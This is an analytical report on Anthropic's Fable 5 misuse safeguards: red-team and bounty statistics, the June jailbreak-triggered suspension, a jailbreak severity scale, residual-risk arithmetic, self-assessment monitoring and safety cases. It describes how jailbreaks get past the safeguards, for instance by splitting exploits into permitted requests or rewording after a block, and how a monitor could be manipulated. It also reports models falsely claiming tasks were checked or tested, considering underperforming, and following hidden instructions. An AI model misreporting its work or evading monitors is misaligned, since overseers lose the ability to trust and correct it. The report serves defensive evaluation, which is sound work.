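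The firm reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed them and classed one as permitted work because the model had found and patched a vulnerability. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit. The remaining four produced working exploits, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

How serious those four are depends on what Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done as well without it. This is plausible because the vulnerabilities were public and one was Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. But the prediction is untested. A simple control would have been to give the weaker model the same tasks and amount of human effort, without Fable 5.1, and count the exploits it produced.

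10a Labs sent over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract useful information in conversation on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects. It succeeded on none of the harmful subjects and two of the dual-use ones. With samples of this size, the true success rates could be as high as about 3% for harmful subjects and 7% for dual-use ones.

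Anthropic also updated its automated attacker's tasks and ran the whole set eight times on each model. Scoring now depends less on judgement, because an attack counts as successful only if an automatic check confirms the result, for example that the attacker has encrypted a directory and taken control of the key. On the updated set, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

### What zero successes prove

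The private bounty's result of no successes in 2,000 submissions sounds close to proof. To see how much it establishes, suppose that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of no successes in *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

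*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*N*</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ *N*.

The limit for 2,000 attempts is about 0.15%, or one success in roughly 670. At the public bounty's pace of 100 attempts an hour, an attacker with that success rate would break the safeguards about every seven hours. Even on favourable assumptions, the private bounty can't rule out that the safeguards would fail within one working day.

The attempts were almost certainly not independent. Fifty rewordings of an idea that doesn't work provide little more information than one. The number used in the formula should therefore be closer to the number of separate ideas, or even of people, than to the number of submissions. The table shows the limit for some invented numbers.

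| What the 2,000 submissions amounted to | Highest success rate compatible with zero |
|---|---|
| 2,000 independent attempts | 0.15% per attempt |
| 200 separate ideas | 1.5% per idea |
| 20 people who each succeed or fail as a whole | 14% per person |

A sample of testers can also leave out the few people skilled enough to break the safeguards. Suppose one attacker in 200 has that skill. If a bounty drew 50 participants with the same mix of ability as the attackers, there would be a 78% chance that none of them could break the safeguards. After release, about 50 out of 10,000 attackers would be able to.

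The chance of success also changes over time. Attackers learn from each block, and a method that works once will probably work again. Someone might fail 5,000 times over ten days and then succeed on nearly every attempt, so the average success rate would not describe either period accurately.

The effort needed for a first success is therefore often a better measure. Evaluators can compare it with the effort an attacker is likely to make. Ten days of an expert's time may deter a vandal but not a criminal group that expects a large ransom. This measure also makes a failed test easier to interpret. 10a Labs' result supports the modest but clear conclusion that its testers would need more than 20 hours on that task.

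The same formula works with hours. Participants in the public bounty found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which gives an upper limit of about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. A team of eight could put in that much work in a little over a week. This calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a break and that the participants were as skilled and well equipped as real attackers. But real attackers would have API access, which the participants lacked.

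Any report of the effort needed to break the safeguards has to describe the attackers, their access to the system and what they achieved. The Institute needed hours to get a single answer and days to get through part of an agent's task, so its results could accurately be described as either "broken within hours" or "not reliably broken after days". Such a report also covers only the effort the first attacker needed. If that person publishes the method, the next attacker may need only minutes, until the provider notices and blocks it.

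### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says the government had learned of the Amazon report, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit.

The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American users and the defenders in Project Glasswing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, raised the concern that defenders need the same tools that attackers want.

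Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The comparison is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities might also work on code where only a Mythos-class model would find any, and Amazon's examples don't test this. Anthropic also doesn't explain how much it told the other models, and a model can find a flaw more easily if it has been told which part of the program to examine.

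The episode also shows how much a red-team result depends on its definition of success. Participants in the private bounty had to complete offensive tasks, and none succeeded against Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got the model to do something its safeguards were supposed to block, but this fell well short of a complete attack, so the two results are consistent.

Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and new safeguards strong. That deserves some weight because CAISI is a government body, but Anthropic gives no test results or definition of "strong", and doesn't say when CAISI tested the original safeguards. If CAISI tested them before 12 June, the government restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly, whereas a later test may have helped end the restrictions.

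On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations, which Poireault (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a classifier trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

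### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute was harder to resolve because developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company began drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version at the start of July. The Fable 5.1 system card still referred to this draft in September and used its four criteria.

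The draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get its level. The table describes the criteria and applies them to the Amazon report as far as the published facts allow.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon report |
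|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do things that existing tools and models can't | Zero, if weaker models really can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or types of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Unclear |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low, if Amazon kept it confidential |

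A score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0, the lowest level, whatever the other scores would be. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that led to a worldwide suspension would therefore rate CJS-0. With a common scale, the company and the government might have found their disagreement sooner. But they would still have needed to agree on the capability gain, which depends on whether they score only the examples in the report or everything the technique could unlock. If the technique had reliably led Fable 5 to vulnerabilities that no other model can find, it would score much higher under Anthropic's own rules.

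To guard against some underestimates, Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level that the scores produce, but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak can't be fixed quickly, if it combines dangerously with another one, or if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

The same jailbreak can receive different ratings at different times because capability gain is relative to other tools. Anthropic gives the example of the Log4Shell flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same output today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

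This is a sensible way to measure the harm from one output, but it makes safeguards harder to judge. A jailbreak's rating can fall because competitors release better models or Anthropic releases a better Opus model, even if nobody has fixed the weakness. A technique that is harmless on today's model could also become serious on a more capable successor with the same classifier.

The scale has also changed how Anthropic reports its results. In June it said testers had found no universal jailbreak. In September it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of critical severity is a jailbreak of a model that is very useful to attackers, where the jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use in an attack. The September statement is weaker because a universal jailbreak that experts took weeks to develop and kept confidential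 might not count as critical.

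## Estimating the risk that remains and watching for misuse after release

Red-team tests estimate how hard it is to get past the safeguards. The resulting harm also depends on how many people try, what the model gives them that other tools can't, and whether they can use what they get. Some attackers will get through, so a provider has to look for misuse that its classifiers missed.

### A simple model of residual risk

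Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains with the safeguards working as they actually do. For one type of attack, a simple estimate multiplies four terms:

extra incidents per year = *N* × *s* × *h* × *u*.

| Term | Meaning | What a provider can know |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of people or groups who make a serious attempt in a year | The ones it catches |
| *s* | Chance that one of them gets dangerous help past the safeguards | A rough estimate from red-teaming |
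| *h* | Chance that such an attacker would cause real harm using other tools | Mostly a guess |
| *u* | Uplift, the proportion by which the model's help raises that chance | Partly measurable by experiment |

Suppose 1,000 criminals a year seriously try to use a model for ransomware, and 5% get past the safeguards. If each of those would have a 10% chance of carrying out a damaging attack without the model, and the model raises that chance by half (*u* = 0.5), to 15%, it causes 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 extra attacks a year. For an engineered pathogen, there might be 10 groups a year, with 5% getting past the safeguards and the model doubling their chance of an attack (*u* = 1) from 0.1% to 0.2%. That gives an average of one extra attack every 2,000 years. The pathogen could still be the greater risk, because a single attack might kill millions.

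Nobody can count the attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors, but only those the company caught. For biology, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. That makes it hard to argue that *N*, the number of attackers, is zero, but it doesn't show how large *N* is.

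Testers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another group only search engines and older tools. Anthropic says it tests for uplift with governments and private companies in areas such as cyber harm and biological weapons. In its threat report, the company instead judges uplift case by case, asking how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. This requires guessing what the attackers would have achieved without AI.

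The weakest term is *h*, especially in biology, where catastrophic attacks are too rare to provide a track record. If the 0.1% in the example were 0.01% or 1%, the estimate would be one attack in 20,000 years or one in 200 years.

Multiplying averages can also miss most of the risk, because the attackers who are best at getting past safeguards are often also the best able to do damage. Suppose 990 of 1,000 attackers are amateurs with a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 1% chance of causing harm without the model, while 10 are experts with a 50% chance of each. If the model's help doubles the chance of harm, it causes about 2.6 extra incidents, nearly all by experts. Multiplying the group's averages gives only about 0.2.

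A provider can still make useful comparisons without knowing every term. If attackers don't change their behaviour, halving *s* halves the risk whatever the other terms are. But whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on *N* and *h*, and red-teaming provides little evidence about either.

### Why a jailbreak should be slow to find

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

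1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

Halving the chance per try to 0.5% only reduces this to 39%. Catching the attacker helps much more. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed try gets the attacker shut out. The chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited tries, is then

*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.208, or about 4.8%. The classifier is no better than before, but the attacker gets fewer than five tries on average.

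In practice, a provider may need hours to notice a pattern, and a fast attacker can use that time. The next table assumes that reviewers check the records once a night and have a 50% chance of shutting out an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded.

| Tries per day | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 78% |

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make any that remain "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Detection can still help after a jailbreak first succeeds if the attacker needs many more answers, but it helps much less if one answer is enough.

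Banning users works only if they can't easily open new accounts. An attacker with 20 accounts, each with a 4.8% chance of success, again has about a 63% chance overall. Payment and identity checks therefore strengthen the safeguards by making new accounts harder to get.

The provider also can't ban users just because a classifier fired, since most of the requests that trigger it are harmless. If each block carried a 20% chance of a ban, a biologist who triggers 18 mistaken blocks a month would have a 98% chance of being banned within a month. To catch attackers without banning biologists, the provider needs better evidence than a single block.

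### The layers behind the classifiers

When a classifier misses a dangerous request, the model may still decline it, because developers train it to do so. But models sometimes answer requests they can identify as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study of earlier models, found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half of those it had identified.

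Other safeguards work after the model has answered. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse, which can reveal an attack that someone has split into ordinary-looking requests. A network administrator might ask for a list of the computers on one network, but probably wouldn't ask for the same list for 30 unrelated companies in a week. Once reviewers find misuse, the provider can act against the account. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Anthropic Usage Policy* lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination among the penalties.

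Anthropic also relies on outsiders to report weaknesses. When Fable 5 returned in July, the company opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity.

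Anthropic shares what it has learned with other developers and governments through threat reports. The September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, weapons and fraud. In one biological case, WDBO reports, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Sharing the details of misuse may help more than banning an attacker, who can move to another company's model.

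GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), an outside survey of such measures, also includes one that is applied before any of these, during training. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model can provide less dangerous information if the other safeguards fail.

### Keeping conversations for 30 days

Finding patterns across requests requires storing the requests. By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. With the release of Fable 5, the company began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Mythos-class models, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services.

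Besides using the records to link related requests, Anthropic can search them when a researcher reports a new jailbreak, to find anyone who has already used it in the past month. But the records go back only 30 days, so an attacker who sends one part of a project each week for ten weeks will never have more than five parts in them at once.

The privacy objection is that, under the rule, the provider stores everyone's conversations to catch a few people. Hospitals, law firms and banks may send material they have promised to keep confidential, and some had chosen services that stored nothing. Anything a provider stores can leak, and a court may demand it. *ConductAtlas* had already objected more generally to monitoring under the usage policy, on the ground that users' interactions with Claude "are not private from Anthropic".

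Anthropic says it will use the retained data only for safety, and not to train models. It logs every time a person views the data, and deletes the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". These rules limit what its own staff can do, but someone who broke in during the 30 days could still steal and misuse the data.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, business customers store the data themselves, which largely resolves the objection to handing it to Anthropic. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November and can still detect misuse spread across many requests. It protects well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, but less well if the customer is the attacker, because the customer normally does the human review.

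### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

Even with the records, people can't read every conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic uses Claude itself to pick out the ones worth reading. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states:

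- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

The user doesn't see this exchange, and it isn't added to the later conversation. It needs little extra computing because the system still has the model's processed version of the conversation in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to read everything again. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the extra computing is under 2%. Anthropic's probe-based classifiers add about the same amount but cover only a few weapons subjects, while self-assessment covers the whole usage policy.

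Anthropic trained the skill in two stages, according to the same article. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Anthropic calculated the training error only on the assessment at the end, so Claude learned to judge harmful conversations without learning to reproduce them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, spotting violations, choosing the right category and subcategory, recording refusals correctly, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

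The comparison standard for self-assessment on Fable 5 was a stronger classifier, a language model working from written instructions. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% therefore measures agreement between two AI systems and may differ from the share of real misuse that self-assessment finds.

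The difference could be large. If the stronger classifier recognises 80 of every 100 harmful conversations, self-assessment finds about 62 of those 80. It might find all of the other 20 or none of them, so its true catch rate could be from 62% to 82%. Claude also learned the task from a stronger model, and 凤凰网 notes that it will share that model's blind spots. The study doesn't count a harmful conversation as a miss if both systems overlook it.

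Two further experiments suggest that Claude is doing more than matching familiar examples. When the researchers compared four sizes of model at the same 1% false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. (The largest did better than Fable 5's 78%, perhaps because this test used different conversations.) When they removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught nearly as much of the missing type as before, including at least 80% of fraud. This is useful for monitoring because attackers will invent kinds of misuse that nobody has labelled yet.

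### Reviewing a million conversations

A 1% false positive rate would produce many mistakes on ordinary traffic. The table applies the study's rates to a million conversations, assuming the stronger classifier would call 1,000 of them potentially harmful and 100 of those high priority.

| | Conversations | Flagged by self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | 100 | 94 |
| Other potentially harmful | 900 | 686 |
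| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,770 |

About 93% of the flags are false alarms, so blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt 9,990 harmless ones. In an offline review, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the user loses only some privacy. Even so, reading all 10,770 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take about 900 hours.

Anthropic reduces this work by grouping the flags. 凤凰网 reports that the system collects them by organisation each night, and that accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user with 20 conversations a day would get three or more on about one day in 1,000. Someone who used all 20 conversations for serious misuse would get about 19 flags.

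False alarms aren't independent, though, because someone like a professional security tester does suspicious-looking work every day and could appear near the top of the list each night. An administrator can add a note to the assessment instruction saying that the user has permission to test a particular system. Claude then lets that work pass but still flags attacks on anything else.

The 1% rate alone doesn't rule out blocking, since Fable 5's launch safeguards may have interrupted a larger share of sessions. Timing is a bigger problem, because Claude makes the assessment after it has answered. To block anything, the system would have to delay every answer or withdraw text the user had already seen.

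When the researchers tried self-assessment as a live defence, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because the attackers could see which wording had triggered a block and change it. Attackers can't learn this from a monitor that doesn't respond to them, and they may continue until there is enough evidence to close their accounts.

### What self-assessment found, and whether to trust it

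Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In the most serious case described by 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. Anthropic sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports. In September, the method led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate "pig-butchering" scams, in which criminals build a relationship with a victim, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment.

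It also caught attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train other models, prompt injection attempts, and cases where Claude took actions its user had not authorised.

These cases are better evidence of the method's value than the 78%, because they don't depend on the comparison standard. They also suggest weaknesses in the other layers. A customer who produced 100,000 violations must have gotten past whatever safeguards were running, so the older monitoring had missed a great deal from one account.

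O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method has a model judge its own answer. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude that a request is acceptable, Claude may also judge its answer acceptable. A small separate classifier understands less of the conversation, but the jailbreak hasn't already persuaded it. O’Shei expects companies to keep both methods.

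The study of earlier models partly addresses this objection. Models often answered requests that they recognised as harmful, so a jailbreak that changes what a model does may leave its judgement intact. An attacker who knows about self-assessment could still add text to manipulate it, and the weak result for live blocking suggests that this sometimes works when the attacker can see the outcome. The objection is strongest when the model itself misbehaves, because a model able to deceive its user could also write a false assessment.

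### The risk that Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is its most recent overall assessment. It covers events up to 15 July and treats known and new biological or chemical weapons separately. Anthropic rates the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It also rates the risk from known weapons as low, correcting an earlier rating of "very low".

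The correction followed a failure that no red-team test of the public product would have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker.

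When Anthropic later scanned the exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about nine per million. That is reassuringly few, although a scan can miss harmful exchanges and a flagged transcript isn't necessarily harmful.

A gap like this can matter more than the classifier's miss rate. Let *m* be the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards when they are running, and *g* the share of attempts that arrive where they aren't. If unguarded attempts always succeed, then

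chance of getting through = (1 − *g*)*m* + *g*.

With *m* at 1% and *g* at 2%, the total is about 3%, and two-thirds of it comes from the gap. A provider in this position would gain more from checking that the classifier is running everywhere than from improving it.

Anthropic doesn't rate the risk of cyber misuse, because its framework for catastrophic risk doesn't treat hacking as a core threat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but he finds the omission odd and thinks the company needs to address cyberattacks in practice. The omission is especially awkward for Fable 5, since hacking was one of the main reasons for its safeguards.

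Anthropic comes closest to giving a cyber rating in the post announcing Fable 5's return, where it says that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, provides no unique offensive capabilities. It also expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and "some narrow harmful ones", and hopes that it and its partners will find the major ones before criminals do. The claim about capabilities therefore applies to the model with its safeguards intact, and someone with a harmful jailbreak might get more offensive capability from it.

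Known misuse is the only direct check on these judgements. According to Anthropic, only one case in its September threat report, involving illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts in the threat report. But the threat report can't include operations that nobody noticed, and Anthropic selected notable cases rather than trying to count them all.

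Fable 5 had also been public for only about 65 days by the end of August, so attackers had little time to use it and Anthropic had little time to catch them. The attackers in the other cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They may have chosen these because Fable's safeguards blocked them, but the older models were also cheaper and had been available for longer.

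## Showing outsiders that the released model is dependable

Most of the evidence about Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic, and outsiders need it for different decisions. A business that wants to build on the model needs to know that it will do the work, while a government worried about weapons needs to know that it will withhold dangerous help. A model could do either without the other, so a provider has to make the case for both.

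### Why one trigger rate supports neither argument

The business can conclude from a low trigger rate that the safeguards seldom interrupt an average user. But the model can also fail when no safeguard fires, and a count of triggers would miss those failures. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives examples from its staff's use of Mythos 5. In one, the model reported, without checking properly, that a software release was healthy. In another, it said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not.

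Such failures can change from one version to the next while the trigger rate stays the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have finished a task. It also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

A business can check much of this itself. It can run a few hundred of its past tasks through the API, with fallback set up as in the finished product, and count the correct results, interruptions and false reports of success.

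Outsiders can't easily check the second argument in the same way. They would need a set of harmful requests, experts to judge the answers, and the provider's permission, because a provider may close the accounts of people who send such requests. The trigger rate can't replace this test because it doesn't count the harmful requests that the safeguards miss.

### The claims in a safety case

Engineers who have to justify a dangerous system often write a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines this, following a British defence standard, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For misuse, the paper describes inability cases, which are arguments that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and control cases, which are arguments that safeguards prevent people from using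 an ability the model has.

Fable 5 needs a control case, because Mythos 5 has the same weights and can write exploits. The best-developed published example is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer sets a threshold for expected harm and argues that the guarded model does not raise risk above it. Three claims support this conclusion:

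- The model can add significant risk through only one route to harm.
- The safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is available.

A case for Fable 5 would need a version of this argument for each blocked subject. It would also need a claim about the fallback model, because a blocked request often goes to Opus. The table adapts the argument to such a release.

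| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The provider knows the model's dangerous abilities | Tests without safeguards or refusals, and expert judgement about routes to harm that the tests leave out |
| The safeguards cover those abilities | Catch rates for each subject, and checks that the classifiers run on every product |
| They resist attack for a stated effort | The time and skill that red-teamers needed to break the released system, with a definition of success |
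| The provider finds and fixes breaches within a stated time | Continued testing after release, a deadline, and a record of past repairs |
| The fallback model is acceptable | Tests of its abilities, its own safeguards and the handover between models |

### From red-team effort to risk

"Five days to break" means little until someone compares it with what the attacker gains. Clymer and colleagues make the comparison in four steps.

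1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each person has got through after each hour of work, and scores answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model).
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. Actually banning the red-teamers would waste their working hours, so a second team measures separately how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.
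4. A model of attackers' behaviour turns the total delay into an estimate of risk.

Suppose an attacker with the unguarded model makes *Q* useful requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days. The guarded attacker then reaches the same chance of success later:

*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r* ÷ *Q*).

If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*<sub>none</sub> the chance of success without the model, the added risk is

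*aD* ∫ (*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*)) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

In a simplified example of the formula, a project takes 200 days without the model and 120 days with the unguarded model, and it always works if the attacker finishes it. Each year, 10 people are willing to spend at least 120 days, 7 of them at least 150, and 4 of them at least 200. So 4 people succeed without the model and 10 succeed with the unguarded model, which is 6 extra successes. If evading the safeguards takes 30 days in total, the project takes 150 days and 7 people succeed, so the safeguards reduce the extra successes from 6 to 3. If evasion took 80 days or more, the model would save no time and there would be no extra successes.

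The more time a model would save attackers, the more effort it should take to break its safeguards. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to hold for several days against top experts. In Anthropic's crop-fungus exercise, teams using the model finished in 16 hours what graders estimated would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If the biology safeguards also held for only several days, a team that could break them would still save many weeks on planning of that difficulty. The exercise was defensive and stopped at written plans, so it doesn't measure Fable 5's risk, but it suggests that biology safeguards need to hold for longer than a few days.

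Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for example, that an attacker facing safeguards makes the same requests in the same order as one facing none. A sensible attacker would jailbreak the model only for the few questions that no other source can answer, so the real delay could be much shorter than the estimate.

### How Fable 5's record compares

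The evidence is strongest for the first claim. Anthropic published extensive tests of the unguarded model, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own, in which Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Some tests are becoming less informative. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98% of trials on Anthropic's Firefox test, so that test can barely measure further gains. The version without refusals also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on dual-use and harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic doubts that this changed the company's conclusions.

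Anthropic's judgement of these abilities also affects how much a safety case has to prove. Its compliance framework has a lower tier of cyber risk for models that help people carry out known kinds of attack, and an upper tier for models that run whole operations by themselves and develop new attack methods. Anthropic places both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but writes that Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to the upper one.

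The second claim, coverage, has good support for openly harmful cyber requests, because Fable 5.1's classifiers caught all of those in Anthropic's collection. But that test uses requests that are harmful on their own, and a classifier could catch them all and still miss a harmful project made of permitted requests. The security firm Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 this way, splitting exploits into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix for a flaw and a test to verify the fix. In these attacks a weaker model had to supply the critical steps, so the gap may have mattered little.

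Coverage also depends on the classifiers running. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for 11 months, which The Next Web considers the most serious matter in the August Risk Report. The failure ended before Fable 5's release, but it shows why a safety case needs both a catch rate and regular checks of where the classifiers are running.

The evidence that the cybersecurity safeguards resist attack is substantial but indirect. Clymer and colleagues allow a developer to test stand-in safeguards if they are no harder to break than the real ones. Most of the testing hours before Fable 5's launch went into a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards and a different probe, and nobody has shown which of the two is harder to break. The later tests of Fable 5.1 are better evidence on this point because the testers attacked the model itself. In Clymer and colleagues'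 example case, the developer also may not train on the red team's attacks, except through the routine patching that users' attacks would prompt, because the safeguards might otherwise learn to stop only those testers.

The hypothetical developer promises to bring a rising risk under control within one month by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to finish their projects.

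Anthropic had a new classifier running 19 days after the June suspension, which would meet a one-month deadline. But the classifier addressed only one narrow technique, which no one could use on the public model during the suspension. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start on fixes promptly but has set no date for finishing them. A month would also be too long for many cyberattacks, since someone with a working exploit can use it the same day. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

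The last claim, about the fallback, depends mostly on the fallback model's limited ability. Opus 4.8 is much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but this is tolerable in cybersecurity because the model seldom produced a full exploit on the Firefox test. Opus 5 did so in 52.4% of trials, which may be why Fable 5.1 still sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The claim is weaker when the danger is to the user, because Opus 4.8 often followed hidden instructions in coding tests.

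### The weakest link

The evidence that the new biology classifiers resist attack is the weakest part of Fable 5's record. The system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each have a section on attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards, with testers, methods and results, but neither has a matching section for biology. Anthropic also gave no catch rate when it narrowed the biology block in August.

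The older, narrower weapons classifiers have a better record, since bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for one version. But Anthropic added the broader block because it doubted that a narrow one was enough, so the narrow classifiers' record doesn't establish whether the broader block works.

The launch version was plausibly robust anyway, because it blocked nearly all of biology and an attacker would have had to hide that a question was about biology at all. This reason applies less and less as Anthropic narrows the block. Since August, the classifier has had to make finer distinctions, which an attacker can try to exploit.

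The example case concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anthropic's broader block is also meant to stop well-resourced teams, which could hire skilled jailbreakers and keep trying for months. This makes the gap harder to fill, because a bounty for amateurs would provide little evidence of whether the block stops such teams.

Such teams might also bypass the classifiers altogether. In the example case, the claim that the safeguards stay in place rests partly on the judgment that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. Anthropic can't make the same judgment, since it concedes in the Fable 5 card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unguarded biology capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not think such states currently prioritize this.

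### Comparing providers

An outsider would want to compare these figures with those of other companies. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, and now requires reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The table shows which measures can be compared so far. OpenAI's and Google's 2026 system cards may contain the figures marked "not checked".

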